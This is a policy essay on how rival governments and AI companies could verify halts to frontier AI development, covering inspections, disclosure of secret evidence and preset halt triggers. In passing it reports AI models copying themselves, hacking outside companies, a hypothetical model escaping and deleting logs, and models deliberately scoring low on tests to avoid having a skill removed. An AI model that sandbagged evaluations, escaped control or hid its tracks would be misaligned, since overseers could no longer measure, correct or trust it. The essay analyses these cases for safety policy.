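4. Inspectors pick a stretch of work at random and run it again in a secure room. If they get a different result, the records are false.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. One relies on security features built into chips and two on separate devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several layers at once. The researchers warn that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced a determined attacker.

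| Check | What it could catch | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Training at a known site, broken internal rules | They see only what the host shows them, and rivals may distrust them |
| Chip registers | Large new clusters | Smuggled chips and stocks bought before the register began |
| Devices on chips and cables | Training disguised as customer use | Largely untested, and slow to install |
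| Rerunning recorded work | False records | Work on chips that nobody registered |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects | Weak where the state punishes disclosure |

Modern training methods also make it harder for the instruments to distinguish training from ordinary use. Early training keeps thousands of chips exchanging data constantly, which inspectors could notice or prevent by limiting the connections between the chips. In later stages, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the best ones, and much of that computing looks like ordinary use. Researchers can also discover better training methods in experiments too small for inspectors to count.

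Two proposals from 2026 differ in how easily a rival could check them. Amodei prefers to block the training or release of models until their safety has improved enough, which requires someone to judge what is enough. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors would still have to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers, but they could measure chip use without having to agree on whether a model is safe. That makes the cap the better candidate for an agreement between governments that distrust each other. Neither proposal would be quick to set up. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July, acknowledges that the world lacks the necessary tools.

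### When there is no time to build a record

Gorbachev had years to convince the West that he was sincere, but an AI emergency might leave only weeks. One could fairly object that costly signals would then be useless, because someone who calls for a halt after finding that a model is about to escape control has no time to build a reputation.

A leading company or country could quickly signal that its call is sincere by stopping its own training and promising to stay stopped for 30 days, whatever anyone else did. If it led by eight months, it would lose at most one month of that lead. The signal is stronger when AI is improving quickly, because a month of lost research then sets the caller back further. A rival would also need less trust to match a one-week stop, renewed as long as both sides kept to it, than to accept a stop with no end date.

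How much such an action persuades a rival depends on what the rival already believed. The costly action that raises belief in the caller's sincerity from 20 to 75 percent would raise it from 50 to 92 percent if the caller's earlier conduct had earned some trust, but only from 5 to 39 percent if the caller was known for breaking promises. The modest measures of 2026 may therefore be more useful as preparation for an emergency than as evidence now, provided the companies keep to them when doing so requires a greater sacrifice.

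Inspection is much harder to arrange at short notice than a stop. Almost five weeks passed between Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators and its announcement that METR's team had started, even though METR was a friendly American nonprofit that already knew the company. Chinese inspectors arriving at an American data centre during a crisis, or Americans at a Chinese one, would need visas, security rules, equipment that both sides trusted and some idea of what normal activity looked like. If inspectors were not already there when the alarm came, a caller that had really stopped might be unable to prove it.

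## Releasing secret evidence to convince a doubtful audience

A company can show that it fears a danger by stopping its own training, but this doesn't show that the danger is real. Its rivals will want to see the evidence, which the company may be unable to share safely because it might expose a spy, teach attackers a technique or give away work worth billions of dollars. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, political scientists who study how governments share intelligence, call this a *disclosure dilemma*. Governments have long faced it with evidence about other countries' weapons and war plans.

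### Missiles in Cuba

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October. Three days later Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed the photographs to the Security Council.

Releasing the photographs gave away little beyond the quality of the cameras, because the Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 in 1960 and already knew about the plane. American analysts had a much more sensitive source in Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West. The missile manuals he supplied had helped them identify what the photographs showed, and nobody mentioned the manuals in public.

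Few people could interpret the photographs for themselves. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that one site had looked to him like a field cleared for a farm. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, promised his support before examining the pictures. Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, proposed sending inspectors from non-aligned countries even after an American briefing.

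The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, refused to look at the new pictures, and his objection was fair. He reminded the Council that in April 1961 Stevenson had shown the UN a photograph of a plane that supposedly belonged to a Cuban defector. The plane was really the CIA's, and Stevenson's own government had misled him about it.

The Soviet missiles in Cuba were real, and within weeks American ships and planes were photographing them on the decks of departing freighters. But the United States never needed photographs to persuade Khrushchev, who already knew the missiles were there. In a dispute over AI, the rival may not know whether the danger exists, so the evidence may have to persuade the rival too.

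### Colin Powell on Iraq

On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell spent more than an hour trying to convince the Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. He played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers, showed satellite photographs and displayed drawings of trucks that supposedly held germ laboratories. He released more kinds of intelligence than Stevenson had, but most of his main claims were wrong.

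The claim about the trucks came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Powell described him only as an eyewitness, so listeners could not know that German intelligence officers had doubts about him. Keeping a source secret to protect him also prevents outsiders from checking whether he is reliable.

Unusually, the Council had its own inspectors in Iraq. Their head, Hans Blix, said on 14 February that the activity shown in one of Powell's satellite photographs might have been routine. In March the IAEA found that the aluminium tubes Powell had linked to a nuclear programme were probably not meant for one. France, Germany, Russia and China wanted the inspections to continue. The United States invaded anyway and found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

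Powell briefly had more success at home. Gallup found that support for an invasion rose from 58 percent just before the speech to 63 percent just after it, then fell to 59 percent two weeks later. Experiments can test the effect of evidence better than polls, because other news cannot explain the result. *Private Eyes in the Sky* (2021), by Erik Lin-Greenberg and Theo Milonopoulos, tested Americans' responses to commercial satellite images and found that images from outside government could strengthen or undercut an official account. This suggests that evidence about AI would be more useful if someone other than the accuser could also obtain it. But a halt depends on a few Chinese and American officials, who may not respond as the American public does.

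### Warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

In December 2021 the *Washington Post* published an American intelligence estimate that Russia was planning an offensive against Ukraine with up to 175,000 troops. In January Britain alleged that Moscow wanted to install a friendly leader in Kyiv, and named the politician. On 3 February American officials said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack as an excuse for war. When the journalist Matt Lee asked for the evidence, a State Department spokesman told him that the statement itself was the declassified information.

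Private companies sold satellite images of the troop build-up, so anyone could check it, but no image could show what Vladimir Putin would order. French and German intelligence knew about the troops but drew a different conclusion. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* after the invasion that his country's services had expected the cost of conquest to deter Russia. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to escape overland.

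The Iraq war had also made allies wary of American claims, and many allies had received the conclusions without seeing the sources. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had a further reason to play down the warnings, because talk of war was frightening investors.

After Russia invaded on 24 February, the method's reputation rose sharply. Burkhard acknowledged that the Americans had been right. But some of the credit was undeserved. Officials told NBC News in April 2022 that they had released some claims on weak evidence, including one that Russia might be preparing to use chemical weapons. The fake video never appeared, and outsiders cannot tell whether the exposure stopped it or nobody had planned it. A warning about AI that led to a halt would have the same problem, because if no disaster followed, critics could say there had never been a danger.

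The improved reputation did not extend to Moscow. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia privately, and American citizens publicly, that extremists might attack concerts in Moscow. Putin called such warnings blackmail. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city. Putin had dismissed the warning because of who sent it, even though Russia had nothing to lose by taking it seriously.

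| | What the audience saw | What outsiders could check | Who doubted it | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Aerial photographs | The pictures, with expert help, and later the departing missiles | The Soviet Union; Canada wanted inspectors | Yes |
| Iraq, 2003 | Intercepted calls, satellite photographs, drawings | Sites in Iraq, through UN inspectors | France, Germany, Russia and China | Mostly not |
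| Ukraine, 2021 to 2022 | Troop estimates, images, alleged plans | The troops, but not the plans | France, Germany and Ukraine | Yes, about the invasion |

### Sharing secrets with an international body

A government can also give its evidence to an organisation that keeps it confidential. Carnegie and Carson's *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) used data on intelligence that countries had given to the IAEA. It found that when the agency improved its protection of secrets, countries shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Carnegie and Carson expanded the argument in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020).

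An early case came in February 1993, when the IAEA's governing board looked at American satellite photographs that seemed to show North Korea hiding nuclear waste. The agency asked to inspect the sites, and North Korea refused. The board then voted 28 to 2 to report the country to the Security Council. China voted against, although it had seen the same evidence. It may have accepted the facts but objected to the proposed response, which could also happen with a halt to AI.

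Carnegie and Carson warn that the countries with the best intelligence gain quiet influence, because they choose which violations the organisation hears about. If American companies supplied nearly all the evidence to an AI body, Beijing could accept every document as genuine and still suspect that the Americans had left some out. The standing investigators who could confirm an AI emergency would therefore need the right to ask for records that nobody had offered.

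### Four ways to share evidence about AI

The risk of releasing evidence for a halt to AI depends on the kind of evidence. If a model can design a dangerous virus, even the news that it can do so may encourage others to try. A security flaw is dangerous until defenders fix it, after which its finder can usually publish the details. A record of a model's misconduct is often the safest to release, though it may reveal how the company monitors its models.

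Suppose an American developer finds that its newest model tried to copy itself to an outside server in 3 of 200 tests and then deleted the logs. The developer calls for a halt, and Chinese officials suspect a trick.

The developer could publish a one-paragraph summary of the result. Rivals would learn that such behaviour is possible, but little about how the model did it. A hostile reader could not check any of the summary, including whether the three attempts were real or the testers had all but told the model to escape.

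The developer could publish a redacted report that includes the instructions it gave the model and most of the logs, but leaves out the passages on how the model got past security. Chinese experts could then look for mistakes in the test, though they could not tell what the missing passages contained. Readers of METR's October report on Anthropic had the same problem. The developer could also publish a *hash* of the full report, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters even one letter. If the full report came out later, readers could use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten it since, but they still couldn't tell whether the developer had written it honestly.

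In a closed briefing, Chinese researchers could read the complete logs on the developer's premises, pick tests at random and ask staff to repeat them with different instructions. Beijing would trust them more than it trusts METR. But they would also learn how the model got past security, and the developer couldn't take that knowledge back. They might also find it hard to tell their own government that the Americans had convinced them. The US government would have to permit the visit, and in June it ordered Anthropic to keep all non-US nationals away from its best models.

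A neutral institute, in a country with no frontier AI company, could repeat the tests on the model. It would need either a copy of the weights, which thieves might steal, or access to the developer's computers, in which case a suspicious reader could suspect the developer of swapping in a different model. A hash of the weights would help the institute show that it had tested the right model. Chinese and American experts could each choose some of the tests.

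| Method | What rivals learn | What a hostile reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | That the problem exists | Almost nothing |
| Redacted report | How the developer tested | Errors in the published part |
| Closed briefing | Nearly everything | A great deal, through scientists they trust |
| Neutral repeat | The result, and perhaps the method | The institute's independence and its choice of tests |

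The developer could also give China the test instead of the results. Chinese laboratories would run it on their own models, and if those models tried to escape too, Beijing would have results that no American had handled. A negative result would mean less, since Chinese models are some months behind and might not yet be capable of the behaviour. Sharing the test also works better for misconduct than for dangerous abilities, because a detailed test of a model's ability to design viruses would help someone design one.

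### The cryptography warning of December 2026

AI companies faced a disclosure dilemma in the autumn of 2026. Most internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are too hard for any existing computer to solve, and the main methods are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Engineers expect future quantum computers to break both and have begun replacing them with post-quantum standards. The companies' unreleased models then found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the older methods.

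The news came out in stages:

- **2 December:** The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, warned of a "significant threat" to encryption and urged the most sensitive US networks to replace theirs faster. In a joint statement with two other agencies on the same day, it denied that there was an "immediate and widespread threat".
- **3 December:** Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms.
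- **5 December:** In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) explained that researchers at the two companies had made the discoveries separately and had promptly told the US government. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

This public summary had the usual weaknesses of one. Reuters could not establish how the two American statements of 2 December were related, according to 凤凰网's *NSA警告AI企业密码学新发现构成重大威胁 敦促加快后量子密码迁移* (2026). *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but Elon Musk announced that older protocols were "no longer secure". Adam Segal objected in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that the warnings had not gone that far.

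The summary may also have revealed more than intended. After reading the NSA's advisory, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda guessed that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that the attack did not need a quantum computer, because AI companies had disclosed it and the NSA called it a significant threat without mentioning any big advance in building such computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces his reasoning. The summary gave sceptics no proof, but if Valsorda was right, it could help foreign codebreakers work out where to look.

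Anthropic had been more open about other discoveries that year. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing was safe. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that an attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. Experts need much longer to judge a modest speed-up like the AES result.

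On 16 November Anthropic used something close to a closed briefing to show outside cryptographers a theoretical quantum attack it had found on lattice cryptography, the basis of several post-quantum standards. Rumours spread before it published, and *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) describes the alarm they caused. Researchers formed a group to assess such claims (Wheatley, 2026, *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation*). On 30 November the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calmed the fears by concluding that, against the current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. After two weeks of private access, independent experts could tell the public how serious the finding was, which nobody outside government and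 industry could do for the December weaknesses.

The companies might have proved more without publishing their methods. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, one party convinces another that it has a solution without revealing anything about the solution. Google tried this in March 2026, when it claimed to have a quantum algorithm that could break a form of elliptic-curve cryptography with 1,175 logical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Earlier estimates had been at least 20 times higher. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* reports that a team led by Keegan Ryan found the same procedure could "prove" false claims, such as that the algorithm needed none of an essential type of operation. Google corrected the flaw in April, but the algorithm itself had stayed secret for only a few days.

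A challenge would be simpler. Chinese cryptographers could create a secret key, publish the matching public key and dare the Americans to recover the secret one. If the Americans succeeded, they would prove their ability without revealing anything about their method. This might not work if they had found only a partial weakness. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Chinese would have to choose a key too large for known methods to break but small enough for the new one, and there may be no practical size that meets both conditions.

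The companies did offer one piece of evidence that outsiders can partly check. They are moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Anyone who connects to a website can see what kind of encryption it uses, so the public will know whether the companies kept their word on their public services. The switch is a weak costly signal, though, because the companies would have had to pay for it eventually.

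### Whether an ally's word would convince Beijing

Britain's confirmation adds little for a suspicious Chinese reader. Whitehouse said his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred questions about who had made it to the NSA. His agency also kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for switching the most important British systems. Britain had backed American intelligence on Iraq, where it was wrong, and on Ukraine, where it was right. If Britain agrees with Washington whether or not Washington is right, its agreement does not help Beijing judge the claim. Confirmation from France or Germany would be more convincing, since both had disagreed with Washington about Iraq and Ukraine.

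Beijing would also notice that the companies had told the NSA first. They had good reasons to, because the agency protects American secrets and has experts who could judge the finding. But it also reads other countries' secrets, and a hidden weakness in encryption would help it do that. In 2013 leaked documents indicated that it had planted a weakness in an American encryption standard. However, a public warning to replace vulnerable encryption would reach China too, and an agency that cared only about spying would hardly want China to replace its own.

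The early Chinese response was less hostile than this history might suggest. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the NSA's warning as ordinary news. On 7 December Hu Dingkun wrote in *Science and Technology Daily* that the threat went beyond Anthropic's published papers. In July he had accused Washington of using "safety" as an excuse to keep the best models for itself. His argument in December drew on the American statements' use of the plurals "companies" and "discoveries". He also quoted the head of Cloudflare, an internet company the government had briefed, and Yehuda Lindell, an Israeli cryptographer. He mentioned Britain only in passing, as a country that had cited the American advice.

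One newspaper article does not show what Chinese officials believe, but they may not need to rely on foreign evidence. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that Chinese AI models helped researchers find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposed Chinese encryption standards. Those proposals are experimental and probably easier to break than encryption that has survived decades of attacks. Still, researchers with such tools could look for the American discoveries on their own, and would trust their own result more than anything Washington showed them.

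China also risks little by believing this warning. Suppose that switching to new encryption would leave China 20 units better off if the warning is true and 1 unit worse off if it is false. Switching is then worthwhile if the chance of a true warning is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. If halting AI offered the same benefit but left China 10 units worse off in a false alarm, the chance would have to be above 1 in 3. Evidence that persuades Beijing to change its encryption might therefore be far too weak to persuade it to stop training AI. China can also act on the warning without trusting American technology, because it is developing its own post-quantum standards.

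The discoveries have already led to a small halt. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused it. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for such work and to see the findings before anyone else. Those rules would protect the evidence from theft but also rule out a closed briefing for Chinese scientists. A secret pause meant to keep research from China would give Beijing a concrete reason to suspect the next American call for a halt.

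## Halt conditions agreed in advance

The pause in codebreaking research began because American officials asked for it, so Beijing has to guess at their reasons. Suppose instead that the companies and both governments had agreed a year earlier to stop such research whenever a model broke a cipher of a stated strength. People would then only have to check whether a model had done so. A measurable condition like this, set in advance to start a halt when it is met, is called a *trigger*.

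Agreeing on halt conditions in advance addresses the suspicion that a halt is a pretext, because nobody who might benefit from the halt can choose when it happens. Amodei asked for slower progress when Anthropic was ahead, and the timing doesn't show whether he was motivated by the danger or by a wish to protect that lead. If the industry had agreed on a condition for halting in 2023, when Anthropic was behind, a halt in 2026 would have looked less like a tactic.

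Halt conditions work best if the parties agree on them before they know whom a halt would hurt. American companies can come close to this, because their models are rarely more than a few months apart and none can be sure who will first reach a capability level two years away. Governments can predict more, because Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023. Beijing can therefore expect an American company to meet any halt condition first, and both governments will judge a proposed condition with that in mind.

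### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has six parts:

1. The indicator is what someone measures, such as a model's score on a test of AI research.
2. The threshold is the value that sets off the halt.
3. The measurer runs the test and announces the result.
4. The required action says what has to stop, and whether it stops for one developer or for all.
5. The duration says how long the halt lasts.
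6. The restart condition says what has to be true before work resumes, such as a working method for monitoring the new models.

If the parties leave one out, they will have to settle it during the emergency, when everyone can see who gains.

### Two labs and one threshold

Labs A and B score 70 and 55 on an agreed test, and each gains 3 points a month. The threshold is 85, so A reaches it in 5 months and B in 10. In this example, neither lab learns anything during a halt, although the earlier formula for the gap allows for permitted research. How A's lead changes depends on the required action and how long it lasts.

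| Rule | A and B at month 5 | At month 10 | At month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab stops on crossing, and both restart together later | 85 and 70 | 85 and 85 | 85 and 85 |
| All labs stop when the first one crosses | 85 and 70 | 85 and 70 | 85 and 70 |
| Each lab stops for 5 months on crossing | 85 and 70 | 85 and 85 | 100 and 85 |

If each lab has to stop only when it crosses the threshold itself, B can catch up with A. If all labs have to stop when the first one crosses, the 15-point gap remains. A can object that the first rule favors laggards, and B can object that the second locks in A's lead, so they end up arguing over advantage again when they negotiate the wording. The first rule also gives A a reason to hide its progress. Under the second, A decides when B must stop, and if A earns well from its existing models, it might rush to cross the threshold to hold B at 70.

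A five-month stop for each lab delays both equally and eventually restores the gap between them. This rule is the easiest to defend, but it works only if five months of work can remove the danger. If the labs still can't control their models at month 10, A should not restart, and B will catch up.

Test scores may also be a poor measure of a lead. *General capability and capabilities generally* warns that AI scores may show which model is better without showing by how much. Going from 55 to 70 could be far easier than going from 70 to 85. An agreement meant to preserve a lead would do better to measure the lead in months.

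### Circuit breakers on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have used preset triggers to halt trading since the crash of October 1987. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13 percent and close for the day at 20 percent. In March 2020 the first threshold halted trading four times. Investors lost a great deal of money that month, but they could hardly dispute that the index had fallen 7 percent, because anyone can calculate the drop from public prices.

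Regulators still had trouble choosing the thresholds. The first ones, set in 1988, were in points of the Dow Jones index, and a fall of 250 points was about 12 percent at the time. Share prices rose so much that on 27 October 1997 a fall of 550 points closed the market at a loss of only about 7 percent, even though the limits had already been raised once. The exchanges then switched to percentages. A fixed limit on computing power for AI can go out of date in the same way.

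China's experience was worse. Its circuit breaker took effect in January 2016, with thresholds of 5 and 7 percent. It closed the markets on the first trading day of the year and again three days later, that time within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended it. Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who see a halt coming rush to sell before it starts. An AI developer near a threshold might likewise rush to finish training before a halt.

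### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. The negotiators feared that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so they included a clause that would restore the old ones by default. Any participant in the deal could complain to the Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China both supported this clause in 2015.

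Britain, France and Germany filed a complaint on 28 August 2025 to restore UN sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, against the deal's limit of 3.67 percent. Only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and they returned a month after the complaint. Russia and China called this illegitimate and refused to recognise it. They argued that the United States had left the deal in 2018, and that the Europeans had broken their own promises and skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. These arguments did not depend on Iran having kept its promises.

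The clause did avoid a veto that would have blocked an ordinary resolution. But it was triggered by a participant's complaint, so the participants could argue about who was entitled to complain. A measurable trigger, such as an IAEA report of enrichment above 5 percent, would have left less to the participants' discretion. It would not have settled whether a party that breaks its own promises can still enforce the other side's. The text of an agreement to halt AI would need to answer that question, especially if one government had also promised something in return, such as looser chip controls.

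### Company thresholds and the Seoul commitments

Several AI companies have published frameworks that work partly like triggers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, developers name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological or nuclear weapons. The frameworks then link tests for these abilities to decisions about developing or releasing a model.

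In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), promised to publish such thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. This is close to a promise to halt, but each company chooses its own thresholds, judges its own models and can change the rules.

Companies have revised their own safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves it had to protect the model's weights from. It made a larger retreat in February 2026, when it weakened its promise to stop. Each change may have had good reasons, but a rival that had relied on the earlier text would have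 found that it no longer applied.

OpenAI has since done more to make a stop practical. Its safety framework from November 2026 describes a central "Control Room" for the company's research models, according to a Chinese-language report by InfoQ, a technology news site. When managers order a task to stop, the system can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds. The models also stop if the Control Room itself fails. OpenAI still decides when to use the system.

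### Red lines and the White House Accord

Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing in March 2024 proposed red lines that would apply to every developer. Under these, AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers. The list is harder to dismiss as one side's tactic because scientists from both sides supported it.

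The scientists did not say how to tell that a system had crossed a line. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University announced that two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, had crossed the line on copying. The models made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials. But the researchers gave them the necessary tools and access to their own weights, so arguably the models had shown only part of the dangerous ability. No halt followed. When OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies in July 2026, only OpenAI paused its training.

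In September 2025, the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people supported this appeal for governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, which left governments to decide what the lines should be. By early December 2026, the only progress between the United States and China was Trump's unexplained reference to "joint guardrails".

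The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, has stronger political backing. President Trump and six AI companies signed it, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Altman has described the Accord as a promise to establish standards, and proposed discussing shared limits as a way to keep that promise. The signatories therefore still had to agree on when anyone would have to stop.

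### The speed limits in Amodei's outline

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements. InfoQ gives the details:

1. Companies assess the risks before each new training run or internal deployment, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or approved testers examine frontier models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control dangers. The government can stop the training or use of a model whose risks are unacceptable.
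3. Outside evaluators work inside each company.
4. A frontier model with much greater abilities may not help to improve later models for 60 to 90 days, and a regulator can extend the wait.
5. The law sets levels of capability with safety standards to match. A company may not continue training or deploying a model that falls short of the standard for its level.

The fourth element is a trigger that needs no proof of danger, because the wait follows every big advance. Nobody has to raise an alarm and then defend their motive for it. Like the five-month stop in the example, the wait delays each company by the same amount of time. But it is unclear what "much greater" is measured against. A company that is behind may never have to wait if the law compares its new model with the best in the world, but it will if the law compares the model with the company's own last one. An American law would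 not cover Chinese developers in either case.

Sacks attacked a different definition, writing that sample legislation Anthropic had circulated in Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while real frontier models use about 10<sup>27</sup>. He wrote that the sample also counted later training, so a start-up that adapted an open-weight model of that size would have to pay for audits and resident evaluators. If he described the text correctly, this is a serious objection to Amodei's assurance that the rules spare small companies.

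But a much higher threshold could miss the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. His figure helps Anthropic's case for a low threshold, and outsiders can't check it. If it is right, computing power is no longer a good way to tell the leaders from everyone else, and a law would have to be based on measurements of what models can do.

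### OpenAI's limit and Anthropic's reply

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed basing shared limits partly on another indicator, *perplexity* (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Companies would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments of text. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*, and a lower loss is better.

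According to OpenAI figures reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and the company's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects the next leap in ability at 0.68 to 0.70.

Companies that want to agree on a limit before anyone is near it may have little time left. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the old rate and takes less than five months at the new one.

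Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Kaplan also fears that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where flawed training tasks have contributed to recent incidents.

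Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models*, estimated how much progress a limit on loss would fail to prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability still rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. In the example, A would still gain about 1.6 points a month.

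Anthropic had a reason to dislike a cap on loss, because an unreleased model from November had just achieved a much lower loss. But Kaplan wanted to keep the measure and add three more: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. More indicators would restrict Anthropic more, so his reply doesn't look like an attempt to avoid restrictions.

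In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed limits on superintelligence that would rise in steps, with proof of sufficient safeguards required before each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the principle, but the companies had not agreed on a numerical limit. According to Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026), they share data but disagree on how to measure progress and when to slow down. Anthropic also wants outside checks and a law, while OpenAI's two essays name no outside verifier.

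| Trigger | Indicator and threshold | Measurer | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| American circuit breaker | Index down 7, 13 or 20% | Exchanges, from public prices | After 15 minutes, or the next day |
| Iran clause | "Significant non-performance" | Any participant | A new Council decision |
| Seoul commitments | Each company's own risk thresholds | The company | When safeguards are adequate |
| Amodei's waiting period | Much greater abilities, no number yet | A regulator | After 60 to 90 days, unless extended |
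| Pachocki's limit | Loss and other measures, no number agreed | Each company, on its own code | When monitoring reaches a milestone |

### Weak points and repairs

Vague thresholds are the easiest fault to fix. "Helps a novice build a biological weapon" can be read in many ways, but the Frontier Model Forum describes a way to measure it. Testers ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates. The parties could agree to halt if novices with the model succeed at least twice as often as those without it.

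A threshold also has to allow for delay in detecting faster progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* found in simulations that its method needs two to three months to detect a doubling in the speed of progress. If A doubled its speed to 6 points a month, it could go from 70 to 88 in three months, past the threshold of 85, before anyone was sure that it had sped up. The parties also need to have harder tests ready before they need them, because a score near the maximum can't show how much further a model has improved. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that GPQA, a science test, was extremely hard for models at first, but they mastered it about a year later.

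Models may do badly on tests on purpose. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI for deception, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet normally got 99 percent of its arithmetic problems right, but only 34 percent after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. A halt triggered by high scores creates a similar penalty. Companies can cheat too, as Volkswagen did with software that cut its diesel cars' emissions only during official tests.

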